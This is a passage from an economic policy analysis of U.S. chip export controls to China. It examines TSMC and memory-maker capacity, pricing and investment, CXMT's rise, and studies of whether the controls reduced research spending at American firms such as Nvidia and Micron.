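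CoWoS was his best example. He said the industry had put enormous effort into the packaging shortage for two years, doubling capacity several times, and that supply was now in "fairly good shape". Three months later, Wei said packaging was limiting his customers' growth. Packaging capacity had grown fast, and it is still growing. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that TSMC can package more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives estimates of more than 130,000 and 200,000. But the chips have become larger and harder to package, and customers want more of them, so demand has grown at least as fast as capacity.

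Huang's estimate is also short by TSMC's standards. If a factory takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach full output, TSMC may need three to five years to add all the capacity for orders it didn't expect. It can fill part of the gap sooner by converting old lines and running existing ones better. It can also speed up some of the factories already in its pipeline, as it did in Arizona.

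Shortages may also last because suppliers prefer them. Huang told Patel that an industry should want demand to exceed supply at any given moment, since the opposite is "obviously less good". TSMC aims to keep its lines busy through good years and bad, which means building somewhat less than its customers ask for. If it builds nine-tenths of the capacity it expects customers to want, it will add capacity for 18,000 chips when it expects Chinese customers to want another 20,000. Filling the Chinese orders completely would then take 2,000 chips from other customers, even though TSMC predicted demand correctly.

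### When tools, sites and staff run short

Chinese demand adds no capacity if TSMC is already building as fast as it can. Suppose toolmakers can supply enough machines for capacity to grow by 40% in a year, and customers outside China already want 60% more. If Chinese orders raise that to 70%, TSMC still grows by 40%. The extra orders can only lengthen the queue or raise the price of tools.

TSMC seems to be getting close to such a limit. In July it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October its finance chief said equipment supply was tight. Tom's Hardware reports that the wait for tools, once three to six months, is now as long as eight. By July, TSMC needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to senior executive Cliff Hou. This year it also reportedly ordered tools at the existing price instead of bargaining for its usual discounts, because it cared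 more about getting them on time.

TSMC's spending points the same way. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and no more than $15.7 billion in any one quarter. To reach the bottom of its planned range for the year, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter. The jump in spending this would require may only reflect when payments fall due, but it doesn't suggest that TSMC could easily have spent another $10 billion in 2026 if Chinese customers had asked it to.

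Electricity and permits can also slow construction. Wei said on a call in January that he worried about having enough power in Taiwan to expand without limits, and that TSMC still had to obtain permits in Arizona. An analyst on the call said TSMC was finding it hard to train enough engineers in Taiwan or Arizona, but Wei didn't comment on that.

These limits change over time, however. The same analyst calls show that ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, was expanding its own capacity for 2028. TSMC was also considering sites in Texas and talking to the owners of Terafab, a factory project linked to Elon Musk, about using capacity there. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make a component of CoWoS packages for TSMC, with output rising from the first half of 2028. Extra Chinese demand would probably have raised output very little in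 2026 or 2027, but it could raise output more in 2029 if suppliers, including the toolmakers, believed the demand would materialize.

### Sales that either government can stop

Suppose Chinese customers would add 20% to the demand for accelerators if they could buy freely, but the U.S. and Chinese governments both have to allow the sales. If each government has a 50% chance of allowing them when a new factory is ready, and the two decisions are independent, there is a 25% chance that the market will be open. Chinese customers then add 5% to expected demand. If demand from all other customers is 100, a permanent ban reduces expected demand from 105 to 100, just under 5%. If everyone had been sure that the market would stay open, the same ban would reduce it from 120 to 100, about 17%.

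AI accelerators brought in just under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. At that share, the full 20% would raise its total revenue by less than 4%, and the discounted 5% by less than 1%. TSMC's forecast for 2026 changed by much more, since growth of 44% means about 11% more revenue than growth of 30%. Chinese orders would matter more in packaging, where accelerators take up most of CoWoS capacity, and as accelerators become a larger part of TSMC's business. But in a year when the forecast can change this much, a 5% addition that might disappear is unlikely to decide how many factories TSMC builds.

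Averages can even overstate the effect, because TSMC can't easily reverse a decision to build a factory. Imagine a production line that costs $10 billion to build and would earn $20 billion after running costs over its life if full. If only Chinese customers wanted the chips, a one-in-four chance of selling to them would be worth $5 billion, which is less than the line costs, so TSMC would not build it. If other customers could fill more than half of the line, it would pay for itself without China. At those odds, Chinese demand changes the decision only if other customers could fill between a third and a half of the line. If TSMC were certain it could sell to China, Chinese demand would change the decision for every line that other customers could fill less than halfway.

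Nvidia could take on this risk by promising to pay for the capacity whatever happened in China, and TSMC might then build it. But Nvidia has reason to be careful after its losses on the H20. In August 2026, just as its first H200s were reaching China, it still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Companies are often more cautious in forecasts to investors than in their own plans, but a supplier would be unlikely to build a factory for sales that Nvidia itself doesn't forecast.

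The discount was probably much smaller before October 2022, when Nvidia could still sell its best accelerators to China. The controls may therefore have discouraged investment that would have produced chips by 2025 or 2026, contributing to the present shortage, but the amounts were probably small. TSMC's capital spending fell from an average of about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $30 billion in 2023 and 2024. But the pandemic boom in electronics had ended, and suppliers had not foreseen how much demand would come from AI customers outside China. A better forecast of that demand would have done far more to prevent the shortage than access to the Chinese market.

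Uncertainty about policy also weakens the case for lifting the controls. Chinese orders would compete for existing capacity immediately, while most of the benefit from new factories would come only after investors trusted both governments to keep the market open.

### If AI spending falls

The case for the controls at full capacity depends on the AI boom continuing. Shares in TSMC and other AI companies fell in October 2026, as investors again doubted whether AI spending would pay off. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, warned that chipmakers would "feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He thought buyers could do so if borrowing became more expensive or AI laboratories slowed the development of new models. Wei expects strong demand until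 about 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

A slump in demand in 2028 or 2029 would come just as TSMC's new factories opened. Suppose the industry can then make 100,000 accelerators, but customers outside China want only 80,000 at the going price. If Chinese customers want 20,000, their orders use the remaining capacity. A ban leaves that fifth of capacity idle. No American customer gets a chip sooner, because nobody is waiting. Nvidia loses almost all the profit on those sales when it already has less money to spare for research, and TSMC has less reason to build its next factory.

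Chinese demand would be imperfect insurance against this. If AI proves less profitable than people expect, Chinese companies may cut their spending too, and by 2028 more of them may be using Chinese chips. TSMC can also delay factories it has not started. Analysts on average expect it to spend $75 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, but TSMC has not committed to a figure.

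The chance of a slump strengthens the case for rules like those in the GAIN AI Act, which would have let exports resume once American customers were no longer waiting for chips. Chinese buyers could then fill production lines that a slump would otherwise leave idle. That would make a new factory a safer investment, so TSMC might build more even while exports were blocked. But TSMC would have to believe that the U.S. and Chinese governments would both allow the sales, and it has seen the rules for the H20 and H200 reversed within a year.

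## Why memory chips are a different case

When TSMC runs short of capacity, it mostly holds its prices down and makes customers wait. Memory makers raise prices instead, and in early 2026 they nearly doubled them within three months. Their prices fall just as readily when demand drops. A change in Chinese demand can therefore change what they earn on every chip they sell, including those sold to Americans.

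### How one price pays for research and factories

Three firms make nearly all of the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research in *Китайская CXMT заняла уже 10% рынка DRAM в денежном выражении* (2026). That leaves about 17% for Micron, the only American firm of the three. The same firms lead in DRAM as a whole. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* puts Samsung at 37.8% of third-quarter revenue, SK Hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%.

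Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design their own memory and make it in their own factories. Ordinary DRAM follows common standards, so a computer maker can replace Samsung's chips with Micron's after some testing. HBM is harder to replace because customers approve it for a particular accelerator. But as long as buyers can switch, no maker can charge much more than its rivals, and weaker demand in one country lowers the price everywhere.

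Suppose the factories are full and Chinese customers, who take 5% of the world's DRAM, stop buying. If other customers buy 0.5% more for every 1% fall in price, the price has to fall by about 10% before they buy the chips China would have bought. Micron would sell as many chips as before, but at a lower price. It sold $54.2 billion of memory in the quarter to early September 2026, so a 10% lower price would have reduced that revenue by $5.4 billion. That is half of what it spent on factories and equipment that quarter, which was $10.8 billion according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

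A fall in price doesn't lower a memory maker's production costs, so it takes a larger share of gross profit when margins are thin. Micron's gross margin in that quarter was 87%. At that margin, a 20% fall in price would cut gross profit by 23%, compared with 50% at a margin of 40%.

A shortage at TSMC limits how many accelerators Nvidia can sell, but Nvidia still keeps about three-quarters of what customers pay for each one, and TSMC pays for most of the new factories. Nvidia can therefore keep increasing its research while it waits for more chips. A memory maker has to fund both its research and its factories from sales at volatile prices, so when factories are full, the argument that lost Chinese demand cuts investment is stronger for memory than for logic chips.

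However, most of the money from higher memory prices goes to South Korea. DRAM makers earned $192.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Chinese demand raised prices by 10%, they would earn about $19 billion more, of which Micron would get $4 billion. If American customers bought half of the world's DRAM, they would pay $9.6 billion of that increase.

Those customers already spend a great deal on memory. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that DRAM and NAND flash (used for long-term storage) will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects these companies' total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. These estimates imply that the companies will spend about 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings, in 2027 than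 in 2026. Cheaper memory would leave them more money for accelerators.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Micron explained in a March 2026 filing to investors that HBM takes more wafers and factory space than the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Suppose it takes three times as many wafers. If a maker using 100 wafers for ordinary DRAM moves ten of them to HBM, those ten yield only as much memory as 3.3 wafers of ordinary DRAM. The maker's total memory output falls by almost 7%, even though every machine is running.

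Memory makers prioritized HBM as the AI boom grew, which left less ordinary DRAM for phones, computers and servers. By October 2025, ordinary DRAM was so scarce that TrendForce, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), expected it to become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips. A maker could then earn more by moving production lines back to ordinary DRAM, unless its HBM customers agreed to pay more.

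IFP reports that all three HBM makers had sold out their 2026 capacity in advance, and in December 2025 Micron's executives said they could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM were due to rise by 45% to 50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) then forecast a rise of 90% to 95% for the first quarter of 2026. Prices rose by about 80% and then 40% in the next two quarters, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*.

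When these estimates are compounded, ordinary DRAM costs about seven times as much as it did a year earlier. The industry's quarterly revenue rose less, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion, probably because HBM prices went up more slowly. Most of the increase was profit. In the third quarter, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), almost 80% of its revenue, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Micron's annual revenue rose from $37.4 billion to $133.2 billion.

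The best evidence on what happens to memory that Chinese customers don't buy comes from late 2026. Chinese cloud companies began cutting their demand for server DRAM early in the fourth quarter, and North American cloud companies took most of what they gave up, according to TrendForce research in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. Memory makers therefore lost few sales, if any. TrendForce still expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10% to 15% that quarter. Prices had risen faster before, but long-term contracts now capped the price of nearly half of all purchases, and phone and computer makers could hardly afford to pay more.

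Customers can also respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, a forthcoming accelerator. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM dies could serve 50% more chips. IFP's estimate of how many B200s each H200 displaces leaves out such adjustments, so the loss to Americans could be smaller than IFP calculates.

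### Customers who pay for new factories

Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between July and October 2026, mainly because it signed multi-year contracts for memory. The $111 billion increase was almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that $92 billion of the total falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2029 and another $26 billion after that.

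Such contracts help Micron pay for factories. By the end of September 2026, its customers had made financial commitments of $32 billion under long-term agreements, mostly in cash deposits, according to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. That is more than the $27.4 billion Micron spent on factories and equipment in the fiscal year. The deposits work much like loans, since Micron returns them later in the contracts. The agreements also gave Micron about $150 billion of contracted future revenue.

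The contracts also make it less risky to build. Micron's earlier agreements often covered one year, but many of the new ones run for five, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. They include take-or-pay terms, under which customers pay even if they no longer want the chips. Some also set a minimum price, high enough to give Micron better margins than at the peak of any earlier boom.

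Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. Its first new factory in Idaho and a site at Tongluo in Taiwan should start adding output in mid-2027, followed by a second Idaho factory and one in Japan in mid-2028. Even so, Micron expects its supply to grow by only a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028. It is short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and most of its extra construction spending will be on clean rooms that open in late 2028 or later. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly half in 2026, but SK Hynix, like Micron, did not expect mass production from its new HBM factories before 2027.

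A new Chinese order could therefore do little to raise Micron's output before 2029. Micron also doesn't need Chinese money to build factories. It had $33 billion left after capital spending in the quarter to September, and it plans to start buying back its own shares on 9 December, with authority to spend $35 billion. Extra profit from China would now probably go to shareholders.

This could change if the boom ends. Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors the company had no "line of sight" to a balanced market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. But TrendForce expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the start of 2028, as new factories open and growth in server shipments slows. In its pessimistic scenario,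 prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

Micron knows its customers' orders better than TrendForce does, but it also benefits when customers fear a shortage. Earlier memory booms ended when new factories opened as demand weakened, which makes TrendForce's forecast more plausible. The new contracts would make a downturn milder if customers honour them once memory is cheaper elsewhere.

### Slack factories in 2022 and 2023

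The last slump followed the pandemic boom in computers and phones. When people bought fewer devices, device makers used up the memory they had stockpiled instead of ordering more. Micron's revenue roughly halved, to about $15.5 billion in the fiscal year to August 2023. The company ran its factories below capacity and cut capital spending by more than a third.

In those conditions, Micron could not simply replace a lost Chinese customer. A rival with idle production lines could take the order without turning away another customer whom Micron could have supplied instead.

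A lost sale also hurt Micron's investment more in 2023 than it would in 2026. In 2023 Micron had no large cash surplus to return to shareholders, so less revenue meant borrowing more or buying fewer new machines. An extra Chinese order would also have given it some of the production experience that Irwin and Klenow found so valuable.

### What Micron lost in China

In May 2023, in the middle of this slump, China's internet regulator barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying Micron's products after a cybersecurity review. The timing makes it hard to tell from Micron's accounts how much of its loss in China came from the restrictions and how much from the market cycle. Stock Analysis' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)* gives Micron's revenue from mainland China for fiscal 2024 and 2025, with growth rates that imply the figures for 2023.

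| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from mainland China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | $25.1 billion | $3.1 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $37.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 7% |

The market cycle explains why Micron's sales in China grew by 40% in 2024 despite the restrictions, but not why they fell by 13% in 2025, when its total revenue rose by almost half. If China had kept its 14% share of Micron's revenue, Micron would have sold about $5.3 billion there in 2025, or $2.6 billion more than it did. That difference probably overstates what the restrictions cost Micron. The AI boom raised its American sales by 83% that year, so China's share would have fallen anyway.

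American controls on HBM probably cost Micron much less. They also apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, so those companies can't take over Micron's Chinese customers. Micron could sell all its HBM outside China, and China's own rules already kept it out of many Chinese data centres. The controls would cost Micron more in a slump, when Chinese accelerator makers might be the only customers still short of HBM.

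In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron was giving up its data-centre business in China. The full story, in Air Freight News' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say*, relies on two unnamed people briefed on the decision. Micron acknowledged that the ban had hurt the business but did not confirm that it was leaving. It would still supply Chinese phone and car makers, as well as two Chinese companies with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo, and it was expanding a packaging plant in Xi'an.

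According to Reuters, Micron's exclusion benefited Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Lifting the American controls would not by itself bring back Micron's lost customers, because China's restrictions would still apply. However, many people saw China's 2023 decision as retaliation for American restrictions on its chip industry. If they were right, Micron's losses are partly an indirect result of American policy, and studies of the controls alone would miss them.

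Micron hardly needed its Chinese sales once the boom began. Its total revenue grew by $96 billion in fiscal 2026, many times what it could plausibly have lost in China.

### CXMT's new customers

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, The Korea Times reports. In the first nine months of 2026, it made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion), after losing money in the same months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. In July it raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai.

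The shortage has also brought CXMT customers from outside China. *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026) reports that the American company HP and the Taiwanese companies Asus and Acer are using small amounts of CXMT's DRAM in some cheap laptops sold outside the United States. Apple, which normally buys from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, asked the U.S. government for approval to buy from CXMT, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). Computer brands began rushing to buy from CXMT when they saw signs that Washington would tolerate it, and had reportedly booked its output until the end of 2027, according to *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026).

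U.S. export controls did little to bring CXMT these customers. HP and Apple could buy whatever memory Micron was willing to sell them, but there wasn't enough. Inside China, CXMT benefited more from the Chinese government's pressure to buy domestic products and its restrictions on Micron than from the U.S. controls. Micron could still legally sell ordinary memory to Chinese phone makers, so the U.S. controls had not left that market to CXMT.

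The controls matter more for HBM, because Chinese accelerator makers can no longer legally buy it from the three leading firms. CXMT has sent these accelerator makers samples of HBM3e, but only 20% to 30% of the HBM3e it makes works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, mostly from ordinary DRAM, so every wafer it uses for faulty HBM could have earned a large profit as ordinary DRAM. If ordinary DRAM prices fell, HBM would become more attractive to CXMT, and the U.S. controls would have kept the Chinese HBM market open for it.

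At the same time, restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit what CXMT can produce. It cannot get the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Daniel Kim, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, estimates that its ordinary process yields only about 65% as much memory per wafer as the industry's best. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, thinks equipment shortages make an imminent Chinese glut unlikely.

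But CXMT could be a serious problem for Micron after the boom. Morgan Stanley estimates CXMT could have about 15% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity by 2028. If it still got 65% as much memory from each wafer as everyone else, it would make about a tenth of the world's DRAM. CXMT says its newest process already produces at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one, so its share of output could be higher.

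Micron would face this competition just as other memory makers were looking for other uses for their HBM lines. Suppose they use 20 of every 100 wafers for HBM. If AI demand weakens and they move half of those back to ordinary DRAM, their output of ordinary memory rises from 80 wafers' worth to 90, or by 12.5%, without any new factories. CXMT's additional output would push prices down further. Computer makers that had already approved CXMT's chips could use its offers to bargain with Micron, even if they bought little from CXMT. Khawaja expects this to weaken the three leading firms' bargaining power over the long run.

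Some American politicians want to slow CXMT down before that happens. In November 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to add it to the Entity List, according to 고, in *美 공화당 중진 "中 창신메모리 제재해야"…삼성·SK하이닉스 경쟁사에 칼 겨누나*. That could make it harder for CXMT to get American chipmaking equipment. CXMT is already on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties and is challenging that in court, but the Pentagon list does little to restrict its business. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would protect Micron's prices after the boom. But if the listing took effect during the shortage, it could also make memory scarcer for HP, Apple and the American cloud companies, which would have to outbid one another for what Micron and the South Korean firms can make.

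## What happened to research spending at the restricted firms

More than four years after the October 2022 rules, a large cut in research should be visible in company accounts, but no study has found one. However, the best-known study of how controls harm American firms didn't measure research, and the studies of the 2022 rules that did measure it cover the AI boom, when many of the restricted companies were growing faster than ever.

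### Thirty chip companies, before and after

Schumacher's CSIS study covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a list of leading chip stocks, on 30 September 2024. He read their earnings calls to identify which companies were affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019 and which by the October 2022 rules. He counted a company as affected by a control if its managers said so, either unprompted or in answer to an analyst. Two companies were counted as affected by both controls, and those affected by neither served as the comparison group.

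For each company, he compared total research spending in the two years after a control with the two years before. He then took a simple average for each group, so the largest companies counted no more than the smallest.

| Control and measure | Rise at affected firms | Rise at other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, research spending | about 30% | about 30% |
| Huawei listing, patent filings | 21% | 12% |
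| October 2022 rules, research spending | 68% | 27% |

Schumacher also found no managers who told investors on calls that the Huawei listing had reduced their company's innovation. This is weaker evidence than the spending figures because managers like to sound confident on these calls.

The 68% rise in research spending at the restricted firms doesn't establish whether the 2022 rules hurt research, helped it or had no effect, because the AI boom enriched largely the same firms. The rules covered the chips and tools that AI data centres need, and demand for those products surged within months. If the rules had no effect on research, the boom must have raised it at the restricted firms by 32% relative to the others, since 1.68 ÷ 1.27 = 1.32. If the rules cut research by 10%, the boom must have raised it by 47% relative to the others, since 1.47 × 0.9 is also about 1.32.

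Schumacher offers four possible explanations for his result, starting with the boom. Governments were also promising subsidies, such as those in the American CHIPS Act of 2022. The affected firms kept the customers and suppliers they learn most from, including American cloud companies and TSMC. And the leading firms had large market shares and profits, which would have protected their research even if they had lost revenue. A company without those advantages might have reacted differently to the same rules.

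His choice of companies may also make the restricted firms' results look too good. A firm that shrank badly after losing Chinese customers might have dropped out of the index by September 2024, and so out of the study. The study covers only 30 companies and uses a simple average, so one or two fast-growing firms can change a group's figure a lot, and it gives no margin of error. Takeovers can also distort the comparison. AMD, whose best AI chips fell under the 2022 rules, bought another chip designer, Xilinx, in February 2022. AMD's research budget therefore includes Xilinx's engineers for all of the two years after the rules but for only about eight months of the two years before.

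The Huawei listing is a fairer test because it came before the AI boom. The affected firms lost some or all of their business with one of the world's largest chip buyers, but over the next two years they still raised research spending as much as other firms did. However, two years is a short time in chip research, and the pandemic boom in computers and phones began during that period.

There is little newer work on the 2022 rules. In her undergraduate thesis at the University of South Carolina, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) uses a more formal statistical method to compare exposed and unexposed firms before and after the rules. She finds no significant effect on research spending or on the value of patents and similar assets on companies' books. The AI boom complicates this comparison as well. The book value of patents is also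 a poor measure of innovation, because under American accounting rules most of the patents on a company's books are ones it bought, while the cost of inventing its own counts as research spending.

### When a Chinese customer goes on a list

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in February 2025, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It studies the Entity List and two similar lists, to which the U.S. government has added Chinese companies in batches over many years. Each time, some American suppliers lose a customer while similar firms in the same industry do not.

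The study used a database of business relationships, drawn from company filings and news reports, to identify 92 listed Chinese companies with known suppliers. It examined the accounts of 126 affected American suppliers and more than 500 other American firms that also exported to China, between 2007 and 2022. It compared each supplier with firms of similar size in its own industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

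In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than the wider market's movement would predict. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample. A few very large suppliers probably account for much of the total, because the typical affected supplier had assets of only $1.9 billion, while the average was $15 billion. In more than a quarter of cases, the supplier's shares did better than expected.

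The accounts show larger losses. Compared with similar firms, the affected suppliers lost more than 8% of their revenue, almost 7% of their employees, and about a quarter of their usual operating profit. Banks also cut long-term loans to them and charged them higher interest, but left their credit lines in place.

The suppliers dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing they would pass the goods on to listed companies. They also won about 40% fewer new Chinese customers. (The paper puts this at 60% to 68%, but its estimates imply about 40%.) Within three years, they had found no significant number of replacements in the United States or in allied countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that foreign companies may avoid American suppliers because they fear future restrictions. The database counts customers, not sales, so it would not show whether suppliers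 sold more to existing customers. But revenue fell, so most suppliers evidently did not make up the whole loss that way.

Crosignani and colleagues do not report research spending. Their closest measure is capital spending, which did not fall significantly. The estimated change is slightly positive, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than a few per cent unlikely. They take this to mean that the controls forced firms into short-term cuts, such as layoffs, but did little to change which investments were worth making in the long run.

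The capital spending result is encouraging for factories but is weaker evidence about research. A chip designer owns no factories, so it could cancel a new chip without much change in its capital spending. The paper also measures capital spending relative to a firm's assets, so a shrinking firm could have spent fewer dollars without the ratio falling. The lost jobs could have been in engineering or sales, so they don't show whether firms cut research.

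Share prices also suggest that investors expected most of the damage to be temporary. Shares are worth what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so if investors had expected suppliers to lose a quarter of their operating profit for good, the shares should have fallen by about a quarter. They fell by 2.5%. Investors may have foreseen some of the listings, and the profit estimate is imprecise, but the most natural explanation for the small drop is that they expected profits to mostly recover. If investors were right, the listings did little to reduce what a new product would earn several years later, and so gave firms little reason to do less research.

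The study has other limits as evidence about AI chips. The accounts end in 2022, too early to show what the October 2022 rules did. Most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and not all of the electronics firms made chips. Crosignani and colleagues also left 17 of the 156 suppliers out of their analysis of the accounts because the first listing of their customer was not the one that hurt the suppliers' shares most. That could exaggerate the losses, although they report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included.

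One of the authors, Marco Macchiavelli, has argued from these losses that controls weaken American firms. The reply in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales and profit, but argues that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors. On this view, a control does less damage if it also binds those competitors. Such a control could still reduce research at every firm outside China, so the reply addresses concerns about American leadership better than concerns about American innovation.

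### The controls on Russia

The fullest data on exports concern a different country, Russia. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, uses records of individual export transactions to study the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected firms became less likely to export the restricted goods there. They also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

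A restriction on one market can thus shrink a company's business in others. This supports the critics of export controls, who say firms spread fixed costs over all their customers. It also suggests that a company's lost Chinese sales could understate its total loss. The problem may become more common, since *CTRL+EXP+DEL* shows that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

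Basker and Kamal's main results concern exports and payroll, not research. The effect of the 2014 restrictions is also hard to isolate, because they included oil-drilling equipment and the price of oil collapsed in the second half of that year. Unless a study fully separates the effects of the controls from those of the oil price, the controls would look more harmful than they were, while the AI boom makes the 2022 rules look less harmful.

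### Did full factories protect the chip firms?

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a supplier can lose 8% of its revenue and keep its research going, as American chip firms largely did when sales collapsed in 2001. That does not explain why many suppliers of listed companies could not replace their Chinese customers, while AI chip makers after 2022 had more orders than they could fill.

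Spare capacity may explain the difference. When the government listed Huawei in May 2019, chip sales were falling worldwide, and many suppliers could make more than they could sell. A supplier with spare capacity loses revenue when it loses an order, but an AI chip maker with a backlog can fill another customer's order instead. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) told investors that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

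Suppose a company can make 100 chips and has orders for 120. If a control removes 10 orders, the company still sells 100 chips and has a shorter queue. A study of its revenue or research would find no effect. If demand then falls by another 15 orders, the company sells 95 chips, but it would have sold 100 if it had kept its Chinese customers. The control removed orders immediately but reduced sales only after the queue ran out. Schumacher's two-year window after October 2022 would miss this kind of loss.

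The idea that full factories protected research spending is only a hypothesis, because the cases differ in other ways. The lists named particular customers, whereas the 2022 rules covered whole classes of chips. Nvidia faces fewer strong rivals than a typical electronics supplier. Most importantly, the AI boom created the queues and paid for the extra research, so comparing the years before and after 2022 can't show whether the queues or the money from the boom protected research.

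Crosignani and colleagues' data could provide a first test of this hypothesis. Their sample includes Chinese companies that the U.S. government listed in December 2020 and January 2021, when car makers were already short of chips. If the hypothesis is right, chip suppliers that lost customers then should have lost much less revenue than those that lost customers in 2019. If both groups lost about the same amount, spare capacity was not the reason for the losses.

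A better test would use each supplier's unfilled orders, delivery times and stocks of finished goods on the day of the control to show which companies had a queue for the restricted product and whether it got shorter. For Nvidia, the researcher would also need to know how TSMC divided its capacity among customers, which neither company publishes. Firms that sell chip-design software would make a good comparison, because selling a licence in China doesn't reduce the supply available to other customers. If controls reduced the software firms' revenue but not that of chip makers with long queues during the same boom, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

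*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, finds that American chip exports fell after the U.S. controls, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Foreign toolmakers apparently had room to take on more orders. The chip figures are harder to interpret because most of Nvidia's accelerators ship from factories in Asia and never appear in American export statistics.

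### Nvidia has the cash

A lost market can reduce research in two ways. Lower revenue can leave a company with too little money to carry out a promising project, which is the effect ITIF forecasts. Or the company may have the money but expect too few customers to make the project worthwhile, which is the market-size effect.

Nvidia does not lack cash. Its filings show research spending doubling in less than two years, even as its business in China almost disappeared.

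| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 9.7% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.1% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 9.2% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 8.3% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.7% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.1 billion | 7.3% |

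Nvidia raised research spending by 8% in the quarter after the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, and by another 10% in the quarter after that. A company short of cash would have looked for savings. Some of Nvidia's spending was already planned, but the company had plenty of time to change its plans before July 2026, when quarterly research spending was 64% higher than a year earlier.

A small part of that growth came from takeovers. Nvidia (2026) included $170 million of acquisition costs in its research spending for the July quarter, compared with $29 million a year earlier. Excluding those costs, research spending still grew by 62%. Higher pay accounts for some of the rest. Adapting chips to the export rules may also account for some, because that work counts as research even though a slower chip for China adds little to what American firms can do.

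In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, sales staff and administration. If research made up the same share as in July, it came to about $7.7 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, and its board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks in September.

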